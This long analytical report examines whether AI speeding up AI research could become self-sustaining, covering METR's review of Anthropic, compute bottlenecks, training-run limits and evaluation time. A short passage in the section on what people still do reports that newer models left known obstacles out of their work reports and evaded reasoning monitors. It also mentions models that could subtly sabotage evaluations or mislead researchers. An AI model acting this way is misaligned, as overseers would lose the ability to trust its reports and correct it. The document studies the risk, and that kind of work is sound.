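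METR returned to Anthropic from August to October 2026 with much better access. Over 11 weeks, its team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, figures for computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team found that human researchers remain in control and that AI contributes mainly as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

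AI assistance seems to have sped up progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Staff with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which is far above even the highest of these estimates.

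Other researchers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. By his summary, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

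Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to independent research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

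The experiment covered only two cases, and authors who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to please. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. Still, the experiment separates the amount of work AI does from the quality of that work, which the companies' percentages tend to mix. Measured by code written, AI did 100 per cent of the work on these projects, but the people who knew the questions best didn't accept the results.

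### What people still do

In every case so far, people chose the question. Karpathy decided that his agent should shorten the time to reach GPT-2's level, DeepMind picked the kernel, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. Choosing the question takes fewer hours than writing code, so it may hardly show up in a figure for AI's share of the work. But it can matter a great deal, because a bad choice wastes the work and computing power spent on it.

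People also judge results, and this gets harder as AI systems run more experiments. As with the AI judge that accepts some wrong solutions, false successes outnumber real ones once the real ones become rare. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 changes to a training program, only five of which are improvements, and a fault in the experiment makes one per cent of the useless changes look good. The agent then reports about 15 improvements, and two-thirds of them are false. Repeating the experiments would catch flukes, though it would take more computing power. It would not catch a mistake in the evaluator, because the same mistake would occur every time. The researchers who worked on Gemini's probes found their problem only because they looked at data that AlphaEvolve had not been optimizing for.

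Finally, people approve what happens next, such as a large training run or a release. They may come to approve these steps based on work they haven't followed in detail. In March 2026, Elon Musk said of xAI's Grok models that humans "are gradually getting less and less in the loop", ABC News reports. An approver who hasn't followed the work depends on the AI's account of it, which may be unreliable. According to passages thezvi quotes from the GPT-6.2 system card, both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

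OpenAI considers the possibility that a model could alter an evaluation, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Each contribution could look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm. If it got past automated checks and human reviewers, it could compromise the research and safety measures that OpenAI relies on for later models.

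## Whether computing power for experiments holds the loop back

Karpathy's agent and the K2 Team both had to train small networks to find out what worked, so research uses computing power as well as ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, adding researchers may eventually do little more than make them all wait longer to run experiments.

Developers already use much more computing power to find out what works than to train the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. About 10 per cent of that paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

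Both figures are uncertain. The total comes from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI had to infer the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. These assumptions give a cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion, and even the higher figure would be less than a quarter of the total.

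*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar split at two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than a final run does.

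The split shows that experiments are expensive, but not how much slower research would be with fewer of them, because more or better researchers might make up for the lost runs.

### Trading researchers against chips

Economists often describe such trade-offs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (aLᵖ + (1 − a)Kᵖ)^(1/p)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, L is the amount of research labour, whether from people or AI, and K is the computing power available for research. All three equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to computing power, and p sets how easily one can replace the other. If p is 1, labour and computing power are interchangeable. If p is 0, the formula becomes Y = LᵃK¹⁻ᵃ, and enough labour can still produce any speed. If p is negative, a fixed amount of either input limits how much speed can be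 gained by adding more of the other.

Suppose a is 0.5, K stays at 1 and p is −0.2. With a thousand times as much labour, Lᵖ falls to about 0.25. The expression in brackets is then 0.63, and raising it to the power 1/p, or −5, gives a speed about 10 times today's. As L grows without limit, Lᵖ approaches zero. The expression in brackets then approaches 0.5, the contribution from computing power, so Y approaches 0.5⁻⁵, or 32. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes for other values of p.

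| p | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI cite a study of US manufacturing that puts p at about −0.4. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought reports that economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Even a fairly low ceiling would allow dramatic progress. At 32 times today's speed, a year's progress would take about eleven days. But progress would slow if ideas became harder to find.

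The ceiling also depends heavily on a, the weight on labour, which Davidson sets at 0.5 and treats as less important. Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that about two-thirds of a leading laboratory's research spending goes to computing power. If the weights match the spending shares, a is one-third. At p = −0.2, a thousandfold rise in labour then makes progress only about 4 times as fast, and the ceiling drops from 32 to under 8.

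AI researchers also run on chips. The ceiling is proportional to K, so a developer that moves half of its experimental chips to running AI researchers halves the ceiling. OpenAI has begun to shift computing power in this direction. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

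### What companies' spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to estimate p for AI research. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, it estimates the number of staff, the average wage, the price of computing power and the amount of computing power used for research.

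The method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, a company minimising its costs will use more computing power per employee. The percentage increase is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − p). If σ is above 1, computing power can readily replace labour and there is no ceiling, but if σ is below 1, p is negative and a ceiling exists.

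Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies shifted strongly towards it. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ was therefore high, at 2.58, which suggests that abundant AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips.

Their second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. A trial run large enough to be informative about the models of 2016 may reveal little about those of 2024, so the more relevant measure may be how many runs a company can afford at close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power, which suggests that they could not replace these experiments with labour. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is below the minimum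 of zero that the model allows but statistically indistinguishable from it. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions therefore give opposite answers, and we cannot tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research computing power. They assumed that it was one-third of the computing power used for training, for every company and year, because one news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would not change, because a constant factor drops out of the calculation. But if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because it is meant to measure how companies respond when they can run more or fewer large experiments, and the assumption fixes that number for the whole period.

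Whitfill and Wu tried several variations and describe the results as similar, but in one of them, calculating the price of computing power differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. An estimate below 1 implies a ceiling, though this one would be high, at about 300-fold if a is 0.5.

### Reasons to doubt an early limit

Davidson thinks figures from other industries overstate the limit, and that p for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. If so, computing power would hold back only the later stages of an acceleration.

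His first reasons concern the economic data, which come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two. A developer that automates its research might have thousands of times as much labour as before, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust a ceiling of 6, but research might level off either sooner or later than the formula implies.

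Estimates over longer periods also tend to put p closer to 0, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganize around cheap labour. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganize research within days or weeks. However, businesses usually also add machines over long periods, so these estimates may be weak evidence about what happens when the stock of machines stays fixed. AI researchers might also need experiments to find out which new way of working is better.

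He has a stronger argument about talent. The economic data show what happens when a business hires more workers, but AI systems that do research could also become cleverer and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, though, and the best researchers may owe some of their results to priority access to chips, which not every researcher can have.

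If more efficient training halved the computation a network needs to reach a given level of capability, the same chips could also run twice as many experiments at that level. Sceptics can answer with Whitfill and Wu's second version, in which the experiments that matter grow with the largest models, so efficiency gains do not allow more of them. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for such experiments has shrunk over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress did not slow.

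That is strong evidence against a σ of zero. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed number of chips, because research staff, total computing power and the runs themselves all grew during those years. AI researchers are unsure how far many small experiments can replace a few large ones. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* pointed out that some new algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale.

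Davidson also finds a ceiling below a tenfold speedup implausible in itself. He imagines trillions of superintelligent researchers working with today's chips. They could tune every part of the software, design more informative experiments and stop unpromising ones early, whereas a factory offers few comparable opportunities. This is an intuition, partly formed in conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could defend a low ceiling. At ten times the present speed, a year's progress would take about five weeks, less than half the time Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 took to train.

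Finally, AI can improve by several routes, and the loop could continue if just one of them avoided the limit on computing power. For example, improving the code around an existing model may not require large training runs, though Ord doubts that such gains would last.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 per cent, even with the limits on computing power. He defines this as effective training compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He published the range in spring 2025 in what he called a rough research note, and it reflects his judgement about p more than any measurement of it.

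### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already got most of what they can from existing data. One of their proposed experiments would give groups of researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how much each group improves an algorithm. If a group with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many improvements, computing power would be a weak bottleneck. Another experiment would test methods that work in small training runs in progressively larger ones. They acknowledge that the final test would need a training run at the frontier, which few organizations can afford.

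In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still considered the evidence inconclusive and suggested cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The survey of managers would probably not show what p is, because different values of p have clearly different effects only when labour grows much more than twofold. If a is 0.5, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 33 per cent when p is −1, 40 per cent when p is −0.2 and 41 per cent when p is 0. No manager could tell these outcomes apart, although adding labour can make progress at most 2 times as fast in the first case and 32 times as fast in the second, with no limit in the third.

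AI agents make larger changes practical, at least in small experiments. *RSIGym* (2026) gives an agent a fixed budget that covers everything it does, including generating data, training models and testing them. Researchers can change only the budget, which is close to what Ho and Whitfill asked for. *TasteVal* (2026) instead keeps the budget at 40 hours on a single H100 chip and tests how well a model chooses experiments, while a separate agent writes and runs the code. If better choices led to much higher scores within the same 40 hours, that would support Davidson's argument about talent.

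Existing results give less direct evidence. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs by the same agent and model scored higher when they used more of their computing budget, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. But the agents decided how much to use, so the correlation may arise because agents kept going when their search was going well. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that agents made most of their progress early and levelled off after about nine hours. After that, they used a disproportionate amount of computing power on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments. More chips would have helped these agents little, because they had run short of good uses for the ones they had. A large team of better researchers with a fixed supply of chips might instead have more good experiments than it could run.

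### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments can replace large ones only if a method that helps a small network also helps a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether this was true of past improvements. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern network and undid its improvements, first one at a time and then together. Most made little difference, and the modern network was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design. With published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total efficiency gain came to about 76-fold.

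Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they changed the scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimate that switching to transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between the size of the network and the amount of text contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Multiplied together, these estimates give a total of about 3,360. The first two gains, which grow with scale, account for 88 per cent of the total when measured logarithmically.

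The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. The study also left out reinforcement learning and did not test improvements in data. Still, its central finding affects how to interpret any measure of algorithmic progress. If a company stopped inventing anything and just trained a larger transformer each year, its methods would seem to improve by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM of the same scale, but not at all compared with other transformers.

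If future methods behave the same way, a fixed supply of computing power would hold the loop back in two ways. A new method would bring little benefit without larger training runs, and AI researchers might never notice it, because its advantage would barely show in small experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) similarly concludes that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most computing power to find and confirm.

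Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the equation C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising A further has no effect until the developer also gets more chips.

But they also reply that researchers may have found methods that need a lot of computing power because those researchers expected to have more of it every year. They had little reason to look for methods that would help only if computing power stayed fixed. An AI system that had to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for them, much as academic researchers with small budgets do today.

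It is hard to know how much such a search would find. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of Gundlach's results, pretraining became only about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale, compared with 2.5 times at the frontier, even though many academics were working with small networks throughout. But they also report that better algorithms cut the cost of training a model to the level of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Some of those gains may have come from ideas that companies first developed for much larger models, but they show that progress at small scale can be fast.

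*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that computing power is the only limit on algorithmic progress, partly because this simplifies the model. Under this assumption, no amount of AI labour could speed up progress by itself, so the forecast is not evidence that computing power is the limit.

### How fast the stock of chips grows

In practice, the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If research gets its share of the new chips, the ceiling on its speed rises at the same rate, from 32 times today's speed to more than 100 times after one year. Progress could then be very fast, though it wouldn't count as self-sustaining acceleration because it would depend on new chips.

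The growth helps less if progress depends on how many experiments can be run near the size of the largest models. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If both trends continued, the number of chips in the world would more than triple each year, but the number of frontier-sized runs they could handle would fall by roughly a quarter.

Capital may become a constraint first. OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power of all kinds for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The leading laboratories can still grow somewhat by taking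 over chips from other users, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that they use less than half of the world's AI computing power. But the same article puts worldwide investment in AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year and expects further acceleration to require dramatic economic changes. If that investment doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion after three years, about a quarter of current US economic output.

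New chips also need electricity and somewhere to run. Power stations and grid connections can take years to build, so more money cannot quickly fix a power shortage. Local opposition adds to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over three years. That sum is less than a tenth of one year's worldwide investment, so opposition has not yet reduced the total much. But even a modest slowdown would compound. If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, it grows almost 120-fold in four years, compared with only fivefold at 1.5-fold a year.

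## How short the time between generations can become

The time between generations covers research, training, and evaluation with approval. More chips would let researchers run more experiments, but faster AI researchers directly shorten only the research stage. A developer still has to train the successor and check it before it can take over the work.

### Why faster research is not enough

Suppose a developer spends 7 months on research, 3 on the training run and 2 on evaluation and approval, and finishes each stage before starting the next. A generation takes 12 months. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the generation takes 0.7 + 3 + 2 = 5.7 months, so the whole cycle is only 2.1 times as fast. Even instant research would make it only 2.4 times as fast. To make the whole cycle ten times as fast, the developer would also have to cut training, evaluation and approval from five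 months to half a month.

Real developers overlap these stages, since researchers can work on the next model while the current one trains. If all three stages were always busy, the developer in the example could release a model every 7 months before the speed-up and every 3 months after it, because the slowest stage sets the interval.

However, more frequent releases don't shorten the time between a model and the successor it helps to build. If a training run starts every three months, the model whose run begins in month 0 becomes available in month 5. By then the next run has been going for two months, so the new model can first contribute to the run that begins in month 6. That successor becomes available in month 11, six months after the model that helped to build it. Overlap also means experiments and training need chips at the same time, so with a fixed supply each may slow the other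 down.

Training runs have in fact been getting longer. Epoch AI estimates from 38 models that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't pay. A developer that waits before starting can use better methods and chips. If these together improve at a continuous rate of r a year, a run that lasts T years and has to end on a given date delivers useful computation in proportion to

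T × e^(−rT)

which is greatest when T = 1/r. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year and the price-performance of chips 1.35-fold, r is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months.

By the same formula, faster research favors shorter training runs. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about 32 days. This assumes that a developer cannot apply new methods to a run that has already started, which is true of a new architecture but not of every improvement.

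### Spending better methods on shorter runs

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note published by Forethought, Davidson examines how much this stage would slow an acceleration. He starts from when AI has fully automated AI research. Ignoring retraining, he estimates that software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though it could take as few as two doublings or more than ten. In the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, five doublings correspond to an r of 1 + 1/5, or 1.2.

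When each cycle includes retraining, the pace can double only if training also takes half as long. A developer can use a doubling of training efficiency to train a more capable model with the same computation, or an equally capable model with half the computation, which should take half the time on the same chips. In Davidson's calculation, five doublings of efficiency make the AI researchers capable enough to double the speed of research, and a sixth halves the training time.

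The pace then doubles every six doublings instead of every five. r falls from 1.2 to about 1.17, which is still above 1, so progress accelerates but takes about 20 per cent longer to do it. Retraining causes a larger proportional delay if the acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would make it take two, and by the same arithmetic the acceleration would take about 70 per cent longer.

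Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, which gives much longer delays. It starts with an AI system that took 100 days and 10²⁹ FLOP to train. Half of that computing power then goes to finding better algorithms and half to further training. The system's productivity rises in proportion to its total effective training, meaning computation weighted by the efficiency of the algorithms in use. This total grows slowly at first because the initial 100 days make up most of it. It reaches 1.6 times its starting level after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200.

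In the comparison model, all the computing power goes to better algorithms, and each improvement takes effect immediately. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite. Davidson expects real systems to reach some other limit before then. N is the number of software doublings needed to double the pace of progress, ignoring retraining.

| | N = 4.3 | N = 3 | N = 2 | N = 1.5 |
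|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without retraining | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| With retraining, first run of 100 days | 27 | 16 | 10 | 4.6 |
| With retraining, first run of 30 days | 16 | 10 | not reported | 3.2 |

Retraining roughly triples the time if the first run takes 100 days, and roughly doubles it if that run takes 30 days. The N = 1.5 column also assumes a faster start, with software doubling in half a month rather than more than a month.

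The two analyses differ mainly in how long training takes when full automation arrives. The calculation with five and six doublings assumes that developers have been shortening their runs as research got faster. The spreadsheet assumes that software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025 while a run still takes 100 days. The three-stage example has the same imbalance, since research takes three weeks and training still takes three months. Davidson concludes that retraining would cause more delay if automation came suddenly than if it came gradually.

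Some of the delay in the spreadsheet comes from giving half of the computing power to training, which leaves less for research. But the spreadsheet also adds new training to the old total, as if the AI could keep everything it had learned. A successor with a new architecture may have to start again from random weights, which would take longer. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil of Epoch AI has made a version that trains from scratch, but doesn't give its results. Neither of Davidson's analyses includes time for evaluation and approval.

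### Whether more chips can shorten a run

The sixth doubling allows a training run half as long only if the chips stay in use as runs get shorter. Davidson warns that retraining could slow progress much more if developers cannot spread training over enough chips.

The gradient steps of a run have to follow one another, because each starts from the weights that the last one produced. But chips can divide a batch between them, so a developer with more chips can use larger batches and take fewer steps. A larger batch also gives a more reliable estimate of how to change the weights. In a simple model from 2018, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) describe in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, a step with a batch of size b reduces the loss by

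ΔL = ΔLₘₐₓ / (1 + B/b)

where ΔLₘₐₓ is the reduction from an unlimited batch and B measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary. A batch one tenth the size of B achieves 9 per cent of the maximum, a batch equal to B achieves 50 per cent, and one ten times as large achieves 91 per cent. The first tenfold increase makes each step 5.5 times as useful, but the next makes it only 1.8 times as useful. Researchers call the size beyond which larger batches bring sharply diminishing returns the critical batch size.

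Larger batches sped up the training of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, but only up to a point. According to *Power Lines* (2025), a 64-fold increase in batch size, from 65,000 tokens to 4 million, cut the training time 57-fold, from three days to 76 minutes. Later doubling the batch from about 8 million tokens to 17 million brought no further speed-up. By the formula in *Power Lines*, the critical size was about 12 million tokens.

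Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly for two open models, with one and seven billion weights. They took saved copies from different points in training, continued each for 2 billion tokens with various batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that gave nearly the same loss as the smaller ones. The critical size started close to zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at a batch of around 17 million tokens. By starting with a small batch and doubling it twice during the run, they trained the smaller model to a slightly lower loss in 43 per cent fewer steps.

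The critical batch size was similar for both models, so a larger successor may not be able to use a larger batch just because it has more weights. More training text does seem to allow one. Earlier studies that Merrill and colleagues cite found that the critical size grows with the square root of the amount of text, so a developer with four times as much text would need only twice as many steps. The K2 Team's batch of 33.5 million tokens, for a run on 15.1 trillion, is broadly consistent with this. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) adds that the useful degree of parallelism also depends on the task, the optimizer, how carefully developers tune the run, and how good a model they want.

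A training step also has a minimum length, because each layer of a network needs the output of the layer before it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider a network of 100 blocks, each with two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, or 400 operations in sequence. They assume that starting an operation on a chip and passing on its result take at least about 9 microseconds, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips the developer has. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* also describes this latency as a limit on training speed. If the largest K2 model were 100 blocks deep, its 450,000 steps would take at least 27 minutes, which is far less time than present runs take.

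The time needed to move data becomes a problem much earlier. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory. To run at full speed, it has to use each number it fetches many times, which requires matrices of at least about 900 by 900. Spreading a run over more chips leaves each with smaller matrices, until the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for results from other chips. Extra chips still help at this stage, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas imply that ten times as many would make a run only about five times as fast.

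Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that in a three-month training run on H100s, chip utilization falls below 80 per cent of what a single chip can achieve once the run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A three-month run of more than about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP would be impossible at any level of efficiency. The largest run at the time had used around 10²⁶ FLOP.

Both limits grow with the square of the training time. Halving the time halves the number of steps and therefore the amount of text. That much text suits a network about half as large, so the run uses a quarter of the computation. The same relationship also gives the shortest run for a given amount of computation.

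| Computation for the run | Shortest run that uses the chips well | Shortest possible run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 days | 5 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 20 days | 15 hours |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 65 days | 2 days |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 204 days | 6.5 days |

Davidson's spreadsheet starts with a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, so by these figures the chips would already be waiting for data. A developer at either limit also gains less from more efficient training than Davidson assumes. To halve the training time, it would have to cut the computation to a quarter, which takes two software doublings instead of one. The pace of progress would then double every seven software doublings instead of every six. Progress would still accelerate, with an r of about 1.14.

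Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their estimates of computation could be off by one or two orders of magnitude, which means the times in the table could be off by a factor of three to ten. Their simplified formulas assume a batch of 4 million tokens. If a batch as large as the K2 Team's worked equally well, the times would be about an eighth as long. Under a more optimistic estimate of how fast the critical batch size grows, the limit on efficient three-month runs would rise to 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

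Better hardware could also raise the efficient limit, mainly if delays and connection speeds improved together. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, cutting every delay to a tenth would raise the limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ FLOP. Connecting all the chips at the speed now possible only within a small group would raise it to 4 × 10²⁹, and doing both would raise it to 5 × 10³¹. Faster chips can lower the limit if their memory and connections don't improve enough to match. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, this is why the H100 has a lower limit than its slower predecessor, the A100.

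For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, then, hardware would allow a developer with enough chips to train a successor in weeks, and perhaps in days with larger batches. That would be much less than three months, but it would still set a minimum time between generations.

### Waiting for the model to finish its attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate the attempts it learns from, one token after another, whereas the text for pretraining exists before the run begins. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating these attempts takes 50 to 80 per cent of each training step's time. The researchers trained a model with about 500 billion weights at the Chinese technology company Meituan.

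A few very long answers can delay training. In Hu and colleagues' data, the longest one per cent of answers were more than ten times as long as the typical one. Extra computing power cannot speed up a single answer much, because the main delay is in moving data from memory for every token. If training waits for the last answer, most of the chips sit idle. Developers could abandon the slowest answers, but these often contain the long reasoning that the model can learn the most from.

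DORA, Hu and colleagues' system, lets a long attempt continue under the old weights while training goes on with the finished attempts, then uses the long one in a later step. On public benchmarks, this made the whole process up to 2.12 times as fast without harming the result. The model learns partly from answers that an earlier version wrote, so DORA limits how many updates behind the current model that version can be.

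Standard methods also wait for several attempts at the same problem to finish so that they can compare the scores. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) removes this wait by making one attempt at each problem and training on it as soon as it finishes. It still has to handle attempts made by outdated versions of the model.

Agents take longer because they also wait for their tools. *Heddle* (2026) found that the slowest attempts at a coding task took more than four times as long as the median. If an agent writes a million tokens per attempt, which is Ord's guess for a task that takes a person an hour or two, at 100 tokens a second, each attempt takes 2.8 hours. A run of 1,000 steps that waits for a round of attempts to finish before each step would then take nearly four months. If the run can use attempts that began up to ten updates earlier, ten steps fit into the time of one attempt, and the run could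 take as little as 12 days.

With longer tasks, even this may not be enough. In his article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord cites the writer Steve Newman, who points out that a model would learn very slowly from month-long projects because it might get only one bit of information from each. A developer can collect more in total by running thousands of projects at once. But the model has to finish a project before it can use the result to do better on the next one, and finishing may include waiting for experiments. Training AI systems on whole research projects could therefore lengthen the time between generations.

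People who study the training methods have to wait as well. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* notes that longer reinforcement learning runs slow each cycle of research. A developer could shorten the wait by making the model write faster, or by separately scoring the parts of a project that can be judged reliably.

### Improvements that need no new pretraining

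A developer can make some improvements without pretraining a new network. Ord points out that the feedback loops in AI development range from seconds for changes to the code around a model, to months for better pretraining, to decades for a new way of making chips. The faster loops could continue while a slower one finishes.

A developer can save time most directly by post-training an existing network. The K2 Team took 13.3 days to post-train its largest model, not counting preparation. If the developer in the three-stage example replaced its three-month run with two weeks of post-training, the generation would take 0.7 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.2 months instead of 5.7. Reinforcement learning on long tasks would use up some of the time saved. Post-training depends heavily on what the network learned in pretraining, so repeated rounds on the same network would probably bring smaller and smaller gains.

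Better prompts and tools can take effect within hours. An agent might write a program that finds errors in experimental logs, and every copy of the agent could use it the same day. Such a program may almost eliminate one delay, and improving the program further would then save little time.

Reducing the computation needed each time a model is used lets the same chips run more AI researchers. One way is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Since moving data from memory limits how fast a model generates text, going from 16 bits to 8 could nearly double its speed. A developer can halve the bits at most four times, from 16 down to 1, and the model's quality may drop well before that. Other methods can also reduce the computation per use, but more AI researchers would need more experiments to work on.

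Davidson thinks these improvements could allow a very fast acceleration if they are large. His spreadsheet gives a rough range. For N = 3, software reaches infinity in 5 months if every improvement takes effect at once, and in 16 months if improvements have to go through training that initially takes 100 days. A mixture would fall in between. Nobody has measured what share of recent progress would have been possible without new pretraining.

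### Evaluation and approval

In the three-stage example, evaluation and approval took 2 of the original 12 months. They still take 2 months after AI speeds up the research and post-training replaces the full run, which together shorten the total to 3.2 months. Even if the other stages were instant, a developer that spent two months on evaluation and approval could complete only six generations a year.

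AI can write tests and run many of them at once, so this stage can become shorter too. Some parts are hard to shorten, because testing whether a model can work for three days without losing track of its goal requires letting it work for three days. If testing finds a serious fault, developers have to fix it and test again. Outside review also takes time. METR's review of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 lasted 11 weeks, although it took place alongside development and did not delay a model.

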